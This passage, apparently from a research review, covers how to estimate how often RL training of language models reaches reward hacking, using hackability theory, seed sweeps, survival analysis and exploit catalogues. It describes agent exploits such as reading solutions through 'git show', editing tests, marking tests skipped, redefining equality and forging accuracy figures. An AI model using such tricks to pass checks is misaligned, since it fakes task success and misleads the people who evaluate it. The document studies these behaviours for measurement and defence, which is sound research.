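- If every room is worth 1 and the proxy pays only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because of a single pair. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is better than cleaning the attic alone, but earns less. Four policies earn the full proxy reward, and three of them leave a room dirty.
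- If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, it reverses no pair, so it counts as unhackable. Even so, a robot that skips the kitchen earns full marks.
- If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy pays the same for each, one pair is again reversed. But the only policy with the top proxy score cleans the whole house.

So a proxy can be unhackable and still give full reward for unfinished work. It can also be hackable even if the policy that gets the most reward does the task as intended. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that future work weight the misranked policies by how likely training is to encounter them, a probability that can't be determined from a list of policies.

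Checking only deterministic policies can also miss reversals. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may randomise freely, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or value them all equally. They also proved that for any finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy does neither. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted) all lie on one line. Language models sample their actions, so a proxy that passes a check of every deterministic policy may still misrank the policies that training moves through.

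The list of deterministic policies is still enough to find the highest possible score. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a deterministic policy. The reward is linear in the visit counts, so some corner always attains the maximum. When they gradually turned a proxy away from the true reward in a problem with two states and two actions, the best policy stayed at one corner until the angle passed a threshold, then jumped to another.

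Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often optimising a proxy harder ends up lowering the true reward. They generated small gridworlds, cliff walks, random problems and trees, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended each pair to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. Then they solved each problem at increasing levels of optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell. This is the closest these studies come to a base rate, but it covers only randomly generated rewards and counts even tiny falls. A reward written by an engineer could be much better or worse.

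Other toy studies build the exploit in. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generated three random problems with six states and three actions, and listed all 3⁶ = 729 policies in each. The experimenters chose each proxy's bonus so that the policy with the highest proxy reward would fall in the bottom quarter by true reward. Listing every policy let them use exact rankings to make this choice, and the three policies ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles. These percentiles don't show how often rewards go this wrong, because the experimenters selected for low rankings.

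*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) checked just two hand-written policies, on 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt got a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the one that takes dirt to the bin got 23.9 and 3.6. A check like this takes minutes and is worth doing before any training run, because it confirms that the loophole gets about as much proxy reward as doing the task properly. It doesn't show how many other policies use the loophole.

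### How far enumeration can go

If the reporting agent has n yes-or-no inputs, there are 3^(n+1) settings to check in 2ⁿ situations each, so checking them all takes 3 × 6ⁿ sums. At a billion sums per second, this takes a fifth of a second for 10 inputs, 24 minutes for 15, about four months for 20, and 2,700 years for 25.

Adding weights increases the work just as much. An agent with two inputs, a hidden layer of four units and one output has 17 weights, which gives 129 million settings at three values per weight and 763 billion at five. Some of these settings are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the behaviour. *AskewSGD* (2022), which compares gradient methods with an exhaustive search over a network of nine two-valued weights, notes that many of the 512 settings are equivalent in this way. With four hidden units, this symmetry can reduce the number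 of settings to check by a factor of 24 at most.

The number of policies grows at a similar pace. A five-by-five grid with four moves has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. Finding the best one doesn't require listing them all. Karwowski and colleagues solved problems with up to 512 states by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how much reward each state leads to. In a gridworld where the agent learns to fetch cheese from a corner, one can also compute exactly how far any policy falls short of the best one. But these methods don't count how many policies or weight settings share a behaviour.

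When a network has too many possible settings to check, researchers have to sample them. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with only seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. It has about 2,000 weights, so even if each weight could take only three values, the number of settings would have 955 digits. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ random settings, and in one analysis of 10⁸ draws they left out every function that had appeared only once, because a frequency based on one sighting is unreliable. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, needed only 10,000 draws per network design to find that over 3% of the simplest random networks could balance a pole on a cart.

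Sampling therefore works well for common behaviours and fails for rare ones. An exploit with a volume of 10⁻¹² would probably not appear in ten billion draws. It makes sense to test the sampler first on a network small enough to enumerate, then enlarge the network in steps to find the size at which the exploit stops appearing in the sample.

### What small environments leave out

The largest omission is pretraining. The reporting agent starts from random weights, whereas a language model starts from weights that already encode much about code, tests and the shortcuts people take. The starting point can decide the result even in a gridworld. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses one in which the agent should water tomatoes but can instead step on a sprinkler square that makes them all look watered. The experimenters saw no reward hacking when training began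 from a policy that had already learned to water tomatoes in a simpler layout, and had to start from random weights to get any. Pretraining can also make exploits more likely, as when Lyu and colleagues' policy began to find loopholes only after fine-tuning on examples of them. A volume measured over random weights would miss both effects.

Exploits are harder to define for a language model than for the toy agent. The toy agent's rule is a table with four entries, so it is clear whether two settings share the same rule. A language model can rewrite a test function in many different ways, so counting its exploits requires a detector, which will mislabel some cases. The toy's designer also made "the log is unreadable" one of the agent's two inputs, so the agent is always told when this is true. A language model has to find that fact in thousands of words of context, and may never do so.

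The toy agent can hardly avoid the exploit because it has only two actions, and a few random tries in each situation will show it which reports are rewarded. A large action space makes an exploit easier to miss. If a model chooses each word from 50,000 options, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 words, and training covers only the few that the model samples. Whether these include an exploit depends on the initial exploit probability, which has no real counterpart in a toy where every action is easy to try.

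## Running many seeds and estimating the hazard of onset

Language models are too large for anyone to calculate an exploit's reach frequency F(T) exactly, so an experimenter has to estimate it with a seed sweep, a set of runs of one recipe with different seeds. Each data point requires a full training run.

### Setting up the sweep

The experimenter first fixes the recipe and the horizon T, the number of steps each run will last. The horizon belongs to the recipe because it usually determines the learning rate, which scales the weight changes at each step. A 400-step run therefore usually differs from the first 400 steps of a 4,000-step run. Deng and colleagues, for example, lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. If such a curve ends at zero, the learning rate at step 360 is about 2% of its peak in a 400-step run and about 98% in a 4,000-step run.

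A horizon can also be too short for the model to learn anything. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found no reward hacking in some runs of 768 to 3,072 steps, far fewer than the roughly one million in the original study. It warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The right horizon also depends on the loophole. Qwen models learn to rewrite run_tests() within about 100 steps, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems, found that they learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

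Experimenters also have to decide which random choices the seed controls. It can set the initial values of any new weights, the order of the tasks and the sampled rollouts. Deng and colleagues hold the task order fixed within a recipe, and two of their recipes differ only in which random order they use. The spread among runs of one recipe therefore leaves out the effect of task order. An experimenter who reshuffles the tasks for every run would measure a different reach frequency. Either choice is reasonable, but experimenters have to report which one they made.

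Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that a run can be repeated. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes that its software libraries can produce different results from the same seed. Anyone who wants to study a particular run later should therefore save its rollouts and checkpoints.

For each run, the experimenter then records the onset step or, if there was no onset, the last step. The exploit's share of responses at every step is also worth recording. In the keyword environment of Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model gets a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When the word was "Tuesday", it appeared in 47.7% of responses when the run ended at step 100, and that share was still rising. In another run, a 3-billion-parameter model showed no sign of hacking within 100 steps. With an onset threshold of one half, both runs are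 censored at step 100, though the first was plainly about to cross the threshold.

An experimenter who saves only occasional checkpoints knows only that the onset fell between two of them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed the appearance of ordinary skills in language models by taking the midpoint between the last checkpoint without the skill and the first one with it. They also used a binary search, which needs about eight tests to locate the onset among 154 checkpoints. The search works only if the skill persists once it appears, which they checked. It could miss the first onset of an intermittent exploit. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classified 67% of observed hacking as gradual, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent.

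All the runs in a typical sweep start from the same pretrained model, so they measure how often training reaches the exploit from that model alone, however many runs there are. Khalifa and colleagues trained several models in the same way and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 17% of Qwen3-8B's and 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's were hacks.

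Even two models pretrained in the same way can differ. Baherwani and colleagues studied the Pythia language models, which come in several sizes with ten pretraining seeds each. Some of the smaller models learned to continue a repeated sequence, while others of the same size never did. An experimenter who wants to generalise over starting points therefore needs several pretrained models as well as several runs from each, because ten runs from each of three models still sample only three starting points.

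### How many runs are enough

If the true reach frequency is F, the chance that n independent runs all finish without onset is (1 − F)ⁿ. The largest F that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which serves as a 95% upper bound. For ten clean runs, it is 26%. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n, and bringing it down to 1% takes 299 clean runs.

Deng and colleagues estimate that 195 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 2,600 hours on A100 chips, or about 13 hours per run, and that 110 runs of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 5,400 hours, or about 49 hours per run.

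| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on F(T) | A100-hours, 0.6B model | A100-hours, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 13 | 49 |
| 3 | 63% | 40 | 150 |
| 10 | 26% | 130 | 490 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 400 | 1,500 |
| 59 | 5% | 790 | 2,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 4,000 | 14,700 |

The last entry is more than the 9,000 hours that Deng and colleagues spent on all their runs. Simpler environments are much cheaper. Prime Intellect reports that a 100-step run costs $0.64, so 299 runs would cost about $190. But the bound would hold only for a small model, a planted keyword and a very short horizon.

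Most published sweeps are near the top of the table. Wang and colleagues had two settings in which a planted bias never led to hacking, but each was based on one main run, so the true reach frequency could be as high as 95%. The same arithmetic gives a lower bound when every run hacks. *Steering RL Training* used three seeds per condition, and all its runs with an open loophole and no intervention hacked. Three out of three gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/3), or 37%. This rules out a recipe that hardly ever finds the exploit, but not one that misses it more often than it finds it.

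Ten runs per recipe can be too few to compare two recipes. If all ten runs of one recipe reach onset and only six of ten do for another, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could well be chance. A factorial design gets more information from each run by using it in several comparisons. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* varied three features of the reward, with two settings each, across five small environments and 15 seeds, for 600 runs. The comparison for each feature was therefore between 300 runs with one setting and 300 with the other. Hacking was 31.2% lower when the reward was well aligned with the intended goal, 18.7% lower when rewards were frequent rather than sparse, and 9.4% higher when the reward was complex. Each combination of settings still had only 15 runs in each environment.

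The experimenter should also choose the number of runs beforehand. If the true reach frequency is 10%, and someone keeps starting runs until one hacks and then reports one divided by the number of runs, the reported frequency will average about 26%.

### Hazard rates and censored runs

A reach frequency leaves out when the onsets happened. Two recipes can both have F(400) = 0.6 even if one typically reaches the exploit at step 50 and the other at step 350. The hazard rate keeps this information. Write h(t) for the chance that onset occurs at step t, given that it hasn't occurred before. A run gets through T steps without onset only if it gets through each of them, so

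F(T) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

Medical statisticians developed methods for estimating hazards from incomplete records because many patients are still alive when a study ends. *Deep Survival Analysis from Adult and Pediatric Electrocardiograms* (2024) gives the example of a device that works for two years and then gets lost. Nobody knows when it would have broken, but we know it lasted at least two years. Similarly, a training run that ends at step 400 without onset still provides evidence that onset didn't occur in those 400 steps.

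To use that evidence, treat every step of every run as a trial with two outcomes, onset or no onset. At step t, let n be the number of runs that are still training and have not had an onset, and d the number that have one at that step. The probability of the whole record is then a product of terms of the form

h(t)^d × (1 − h(t))^(n − d).

If the hazard can differ from step to step, setting h(t) = d/n makes the record most probable. Multiplying the values of 1 − d/n gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still without onset. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) derives the estimator this way. If the hazard is instead the same at every step, the best estimate is the total number of onsets divided by the total number of run-steps, where a run-step is one step of one run that has not yet had an onset.

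In an invented sweep of ten runs with a horizon of 400 steps, six runs reach onset, at steps 80, 120, 150, 210, 260 and 330, and the other four are censored at step 400. Since no run ended early, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of F(400) is six out of ten. The estimate can differ from this simple fraction when runs stop at different times. Suppose two of the four censored runs had crashed, at steps 100 and 200.

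| Onset step | Runs at risk, no crashes | Share without onset | Runs at risk, two crashes | Share without onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 120 | 9 | 80% | 8 | 79% |
| 150 | 8 | 70% | 7 | 68% |
| 210 | 7 | 60% | 5 | 54% |
| 260 | 6 | 50% | 4 | 41% |
| 330 | 5 | 40% | 3 | 27% |

With the crashes, the estimate of F(400) is 73%. Counting the crashed runs as clean would give 60%, and leaving them out altogether would give 75%.

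The next estimate uses the version without crashes and assumes a constant hazard. The six runs with an onset contribute 80 + 120 + 150 + 210 + 260 + 330 = 1,150 run-steps, and the four censored runs contribute 1,600. Six onsets in 2,750 run-steps give a hazard of 0.0022 per step, so the chance of onset by step 400 is 1 − (1 − 6/2,750)⁴⁰⁰, or 58%. The average wait is 2,750/6, or 458 steps. Averaging only the six observed onsets would give 192 steps, because that leaves out the slowest runs. Counting the censored runs as onsets at step 400 would give 275, still far too low.

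With only six events, the hazard estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0008 to 0.0047, which corresponds to a 27% to 85% chance of onset by step 400.

These calculations assume that a run's censoring is unrelated to when it would have reached onset, a condition that *NeuralSurv* (2025) states in its review of the field. A crash from a power failure satisfies this condition, but a training collapse may not, as an experiment in *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 120 steps on short programming problems, with one test visible in the prompt and the rest hidden. The reward depended on the visible test and a small penalty for long code. Of ten seeds without any intervention against hacking, seven hacked, two collapsed and solved nothing, and one met the criteria for "alive and honest".

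A collapsed policy that produces no working code cannot exploit anything, so it makes little sense to treat it as a run that might have hacked at the next step. If the question is how often this recipe produces an exploiting model, the two collapsed runs count as runs that did not, and the answer is seven out of ten. Excluding them would give seven out of eight. Counting them as honest would be worse. Jiang and colleagues adopted the three categories because their original criterion had scored control runs as honest when they had collapsed under another setting. None of the three runs that did not hack in this sweep learned the task, since two collapsed and the one classed as "honest" passed the visible test on only 8.3% of problems and fully solved none.

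### What happens after the horizon

The ten invented runs contain no information about any step after 400, so they are equally consistent with very different forecasts for later steps. If the hazard stayed constant at 0.0022 per step, the chance of onset by step 4,000 would be 99.98%. If the hazard halved every 400 steps, the chance would be 82.5%, and if it dropped to zero at step 400, the chance would stay at 58%.

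The runs can't even establish that the hazard was constant before step 400. The first 200 steps contain three onsets in 1,750 run-steps, and the last 200 contain three in 1,000. The estimated hazard rises from 0.0017 to 0.0030 per run-step, but with only three onsets in each half, the rise could easily be chance. Ten runs of 400 steps can provide as many run-steps as one run of 4,000 steps, but only the long run can show what happens after step 400.

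The hazard probably changes during training. It should be low at first, because an exploit needs time to spread after the model discovers it. Prime Intellect found that its keyword went from almost never appearing to appearing in half of responses over roughly 20 steps, after a longer period with little visible change. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* reports that hacking emerged mostly between episodes 200 and 800, once its agents had become capable enough to find exploits. The hazard may drop later in training, because a falling learning rate slows every change to the policy, and a policy that has settled into one way of answering produces fewer unusual responses.

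Prime Intellect nevertheless concludes that rare hacks are slow rather than impossible. Its evidence is a series of keywords with different starting frequencies.

| Keyword | Share of responses before training | Steps until half of responses contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

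The trend is convincing within this range. But with 128 responses per step, a word that starts at 0.16% would appear about 20 times in 100 steps even if training never made it more common, so training had many chances to reward it with the bonus. The same run would probably contain no examples of an exploit that starts at one in ten million. The table also gives only one onset for each word, with no estimate of how much it would vary between seeds.

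### Two-peaked outcomes

The final hacking rates of a sweep often fall into two separate groups. In the ten runs of Jiang and colleagues, the gap between the visible pass rate and the full pass rate was at least 0.88 in all seven hacking runs and at most 0.08 in the other three. No run had a gap close to the average of 0.67. In most of the intervention runs in *Steering RL Training*, too, either the intervention prevented hacking completely or hacking emerged and reached 40–60%.

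No run ended up between 0.1 and 0.88, so any threshold in that range would count the same seven runs. But a study with few seeds can be badly misleading. If 70% of runs hack, all three runs in a three-seed study will hack about a third of the time, and the experimenter may conclude that the exploit is inevitable.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied two-peaked outcomes with far more runs, though for ordinary skills rather than exploits. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds on counting and addition. For larger models, they saved compute by taking a pretrained Qwen2.5 model, resetting its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continuing training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs with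 the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or higher.

A strict pass mark can create two groups artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also looked at the loss, which varies continuously, and found that its distribution still had two peaks. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest single-peaked one, gave a p-value below 0.001 for the 10% mixture. As conditions became more favourable, the main change was in the share of runs in the successful group. If exploits behave in the same way, a small change to a recipe could raise its reach frequency from 20% to 60% without changing how a typical hacking run looks. An experimenter with one run per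 recipe would see only a sudden jump or no change.

Hacking rates across seeds can have two peaks at a fixed training step even if there is only one kind of run. If every run has the same constant hazard of onset, and hacking rises from 2% to 90% soon after onset, some runs will have high rates at that step and others low ones, even though every run would reach 90% eventually. The skills that Baherwani and colleagues timed appeared abruptly and at random points in training, earlier on average in larger models. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds had learned the repetition task by the end of training, so a snapshot taken partway through could have shown a split that later disappeared.

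Alternatively, some runs may settle early into a policy that will never find the exploit. The two cases lead to very different forecasts for long runs, and an experimenter can tell them apart only by continuing the runs in the lower group. If those runs keep crossing at the same rate as before, they were merely late. For the test to be fair, the learning rate must stay high enough during the continuation.

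### The 325 runs of Deng and colleagues

The sweep by Deng and colleagues is large enough to show roughly how much seeds matter. It covers 33 recipes with about ten runs each, for a total of 75,399 training steps and over 19.3 million rollouts. Twenty of the runs use the hard-coding loophole, and the rest use the run_tests() loophole.

Deng and colleagues measured how well the median onset in five runs predicts the median in five others, using eight of the 4-billion-parameter recipes. They randomly split each recipe's ten runs into two halves, compared the median onsets, and repeated this 100 times. On average, the medians differed by 23.5%.

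| Recipe | Average difference between five-run medians |
|---|---|
| Random task order, first version | 16.9% |
| Random task order, second version | 27.9% |
| Tasks with most initial hacking first | 27.4% |
| Tasks with most initial hacking last | 44.5% |
| Easiest tasks first | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per task | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per task | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% |

Both halves are noisy, so the median of five runs should be closer to the true median than to the other half's median. If the errors in the two halves are independent and about equally large, the typical error of a five-run median would be around 17%. Five runs are also not very reliable for ranking recipes. The rank correlation between the two halves' medians was 0.67, where 1 would mean that both halves always put the eight recipes in the same order.

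Changes to the recipe also moved the onset. Hacking took over earlier when the model made more attempts at each task, as one would expect if the exploit is rare at first. At the starting rate of 0.09% in *Steering RL Training*, a step with 256 rollouts averages 0.23 hacks, and a step with 1,024 averages 0.92. But a run with 64 rollouts per task generates as many rollouts in 50 steps as a run with 16 does in 200. An onset that comes after fewer steps may therefore take at least as many rollouts and save no computation.

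Putting the easiest tasks first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard tasks, on which few correct answers compete with the exploit, are then concentrated late in training. They also used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to help choose four task orders meant to delay hacking. In real training with the same model, tasks and loophole, these orders reached onset 96.6% later on average than four simpler ones.

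These figures depend on how the analysis treats censored runs. When a run never reached onset, Deng and colleagues set its onset to the horizon T. This does not affect the median if more than half the runs reached onset before T. If most did not, the median is T, which shows only that the typical onset comes after T. For the same reason, the 96.6% delay could be an underestimate if some runs with the designed orders ended before onset.

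The zero in the last row of the table probably also comes from censoring, with no run of that recipe reaching onset. The recipe used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007. Its two halves had the same median and 20th percentile in every split, which is expected if all ten runs received the value T and very unlikely if they had real onsets. The paper does not comment on the zero, so this is an inference. If it is right, the recipe had no onset to estimate and can be left out of the average, which is 26.9% for the other seven recipes.

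Ten clean runs at the lower learning rate are too few and too short to show that it keeps training away from the exploit. They still allow a reach frequency as high as 26% within the horizon. The 4-billion-parameter runs with the run_tests() loophole lasted 193 steps on average. In *Steering RL Training*, which used the same model and the higher learning rate, hacking took over after about 80 to 100 steps. If onset time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, the lower rate would delay this to between 187 and 233 steps, so most of the runs could have ended just before they began to hack.

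## Cataloguing the distinct exploits in an environment

A seed sweep can estimate the reach frequency of one particular exploit or of any exploit at all, and the two can differ greatly when an environment has many exploits. Suppose there are 26 exploits, and the starting policy produces each one once in a million rollouts. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each samples 51,200 rollouts. If training doesn't change these rates, the run has a 5% chance of sampling any particular exploit, but a 74% chance of sampling at least one of the 26.

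Reach frequencies are harder to combine. If each of the 26 exploits reaches onset in 5% of runs, the share of runs with at least one onset could be anywhere from 5%, if the same seeds find all of them, to 100%, if different seeds find different ones. If the exploits were independent, it would be 74%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against pooling distinct exploit mechanisms into one rate. Separate rates make sense for diagnosing a particular flaw, but the claim that training rarely reaches any exploit is about the pooled rate, so a sweep should report both.

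### Three rules for telling exploits apart

Two exploits might count as distinct if the model's code or behaviour differs, if they use different flaws in the checker or its surroundings, or if one still works after someone patches the other. These rules can give different counts for the same environment.

*Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair or extend software but found finished code instead. One printed the fix from the project's version history with the command "git show", one copied the code from a build folder, and one recovered it from a parallel source directory. A single environment could allow all three exploits, and also include a test file that the agent can edit and a second command that prints the history.

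| What the agent does | Flaw | Patch that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the fix with "git show" | Solution is readable | Delete the version history |
| Prints the fix with "git log" | Solution is readable | Delete the version history |
| Copies code from the build folder | Solution is readable | Delete the build folder |
| Copies code from the parallel directory | Solution is readable | Delete the parallel directory |
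| Edits the tests | Tests are writable | Restore the tests before scoring |

This environment has five exploits when counted by behaviour, two by flaw and four by patch. Counting by behaviour is useful for building detectors, and counting by flaw is useful for redesigning the checker. Counting by patch is most relevant to the dispute about breadth, because it shows whether training could still find an exploit after an engineer patched one. In a real task described in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), an agent could replace a system program with a fake, overwrite the files used by the tests, or hard-code the expected output. Patching any one of these left the other two open.

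The patch count depends on how thorough the patches are. In the imagined environment, the first two exploits would count as separate if a patch blocked only the "git show" command, while the first four would count as one if the environment were rebuilt without any copy of the solution. Over 100 rounds of patching in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the later strategies often kept an old mechanism and adapted their wording to the new patch, so a count of such loopholes partly measures how shallow the patches were. One strategy can also combine several exploits. A plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten rule changes that would have closed loopholes in that environment.

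### The djinn library and the Reward Hacking Benchmark

EleutherAI's djinn library defines each type of exploit by the checker flaw it uses. It has 26 types, each with a checker vulnerable only to that type, plus a secure checker vulnerable to none. Its coding problems are ones that the language model DeepSeek-V3 failed to solve, and each description contains a hint from which a model could work out the exploit.

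| Type | Problems | How the exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| Test skipping | 125 | Marks every test as skipped, which the checker counts as a pass |
| Import hook side channel | 88 | Imports a module in which the checker has stored the expected answer |
| Process exit | 70 | Ends the program with the code for success |
| Result manipulation | 52 | Redefines equality so that every comparison is true |
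| Validator honour system | 32 | Supplies its own validator, which approves everything |
| State bleed | 2 | Alters the input from which the checker then recomputes the expected answer |

Each vulnerable checker has only one intended flaw, so a program that passes it but fails the secure checker has probably exploited that flaw. This makes exploits easy to label by type, though in an early reinforcement learning run EleutherAI found that many apparent hacks were just buggy code.

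The figure of 26 also depends on the counting rule. EleutherAI discarded two types that gave poor problems and describes the other 24 in detail. In seven of the 24, the checker leaves the expected answers somewhere the submitted code can read them, such as a file, a module or a variable in the calling function. An engineer could fix all seven by running the submission in a separate process with no access to the answers. Counting them as one flaw would reduce the 24 types to 18.

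*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses much broader categories. It gives language-model agents multi-step jobs, such as searching service logs or training a small model, and classifies each exploit from a record of the agent's commands and file changes.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from nearby information that is not part of the problem |
| Tampering | Changes the scoring code or its settings |
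| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps and forges their results |
| Proxy gaming | Exploits a weak format check or a stand-in measure, such as a self-reported running time |
| Special-casing | Fits its answer to the visible checks, for example by hard-coding |
| Denial of evaluation | Tries to crash, stall or overload the scoring program |

In one case of leakage, an agent that should have searched a 50 MB log found a file containing the answers and copied them. In one case of sequence manipulation, an agent wrote plausible accuracy figures for a model it had never trained and submitted an empty model file. Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits and leakage 24%. If a run falls into several categories, Thaman records them all and uses a fixed order of precedence to choose the main one.

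Most or all of djinn's seven answer-reading types would fall under leakage, so six categories can contain far more than six exploits. A fixed list can also miss new exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the classifier hadn't flagged and found no exploits, but warns that future models may use strategies the classifier's rules don't capture.

### Other catalogues from 2026

The number of types in a catalogue depends mostly on how finely its compilers divided the exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 types in 10 broader categories, with 517 example transcripts, of which 249 contain no exploit. A language model was given the list of types and wrote the transcripts, so the frequency of each type in them doesn't show which exploits a model would find during training.

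In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told frontier models to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from public benchmarks without doing the work as intended, and confirmed that 331 of the tasks were hackable. *Terminal Wrench* groups the models' 3,632 exploiting attempts under 11 overlapping labels. The most common label, for code that passes the tests but contains no real logic, applies to 2,243 attempts, and the rarest applies to 38.

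A count of hackable tasks can't replace a count of flaws. Bercovich and colleagues report that their exploits are specific to individual tasks. By contrast, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which sorts flaws into eight classes, found benchmarks in which a few major flaws exposed almost every task. Some tasks also look hackable but aren't. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that for three of 14 tasks that an attacking model seemed to have exploited, only the correct fix had passed.

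Catalogues also miss exploits. *BenchShield* (2026) found 419 exploit episodes in 314 runs, and its taxonomy lacked one recurring kind, in which the checker opened the agent's submission in a way that let the agent's code run during scoring. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers set an agent to search training environments for exploits, and it found many that they had not seen in training. They repeated the search until the agent found no more, but another agent, or reinforcement learning itself, might still find others.

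### Estimating how many types are still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they have recorded some of the species in a forest and want to know how many they missed. Their estimates rely on the rarest species in the sample. If many species turned up only once, there are probably more that did not turn up at all.

In a hypothetical sweep, 60 runs of one recipe exploit the reward. The experimenter labels each run with the first type of exploit to reach onset and finds nine types. Three types account for 52 runs, two appear twice each, and four appear once. The number of exploiting runs is n, the number of types seen is S, the number of types seen once is f₁, and the number seen twice is f₂.

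The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future exploiting runs that will show an unseen type is

f₁/n = 4/60 = 6.7%.

If we set aside one of the 60 runs at random, the probability that its exploit type is missing from the other 59 is 4/60, because only four types appear exactly once. The next run has about the same probability of showing a type not seen in the first 60.

The Chao1 estimator gives a lower estimate of the total number of types:

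S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 9 + 16/4 = 13.

To derive it, let λ be the expected number of sightings of a given type in the whole sample. If sightings follow a Poisson distribution, the type has probability e^(−λ) of never appearing, λe^(−λ) of appearing once, and λ²e^(−λ)/2 of appearing twice. Summing these over all types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen types), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal if all types are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true total can be far above 13.

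Both figures are rough with only 60 runs. The standard error of the Good–Turing estimate is approximately √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n)/n, or 4.6 percentage points, so the unseen share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 16%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any distribution of types, but at 60 runs and 95% confidence the bound is 67 points. Reducing it to five points would take more than 10,000 runs.

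The estimates also depend on the counting rule. If two of the four exploits seen once turn out to be the same, there are eight types, with two seen once and three seen twice. Good–Turing then gives 3.3% and Chao1 gives 8.7. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows a much larger effect. It grouped pieces of text by how many words they shared. Under a strict rule for treating two pieces as the same, almost every piece was its own type and the estimated novelty stayed near 100%. Under a looser rule, the same data gave finite totals, such as about 191 types for one task. The experimenter should therefore fix the rule before looking at the counts.

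If the 60 exploiting runs came from a sweep of 100, the chance that the next run of any kind shows a new exploit is 4/100. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses this form of the estimator, dividing the number of "interesting" items seen once by the total number of samples. Rollouts can't replace runs as the unit, because one run may repeat the same exploit thousands of times once training has reinforced it.

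No published study appears to have applied either estimator to reward exploits. Software testers have used the same idea for bugs, and *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites work that treats testing as species discovery. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a language model's answers could have. The closest precedent to a seed sweep may be *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015), which ran repeated trials to find stable configurations in a physics problem and used Good–Turing to estimate how many had not been found.

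### Where the assumptions fail

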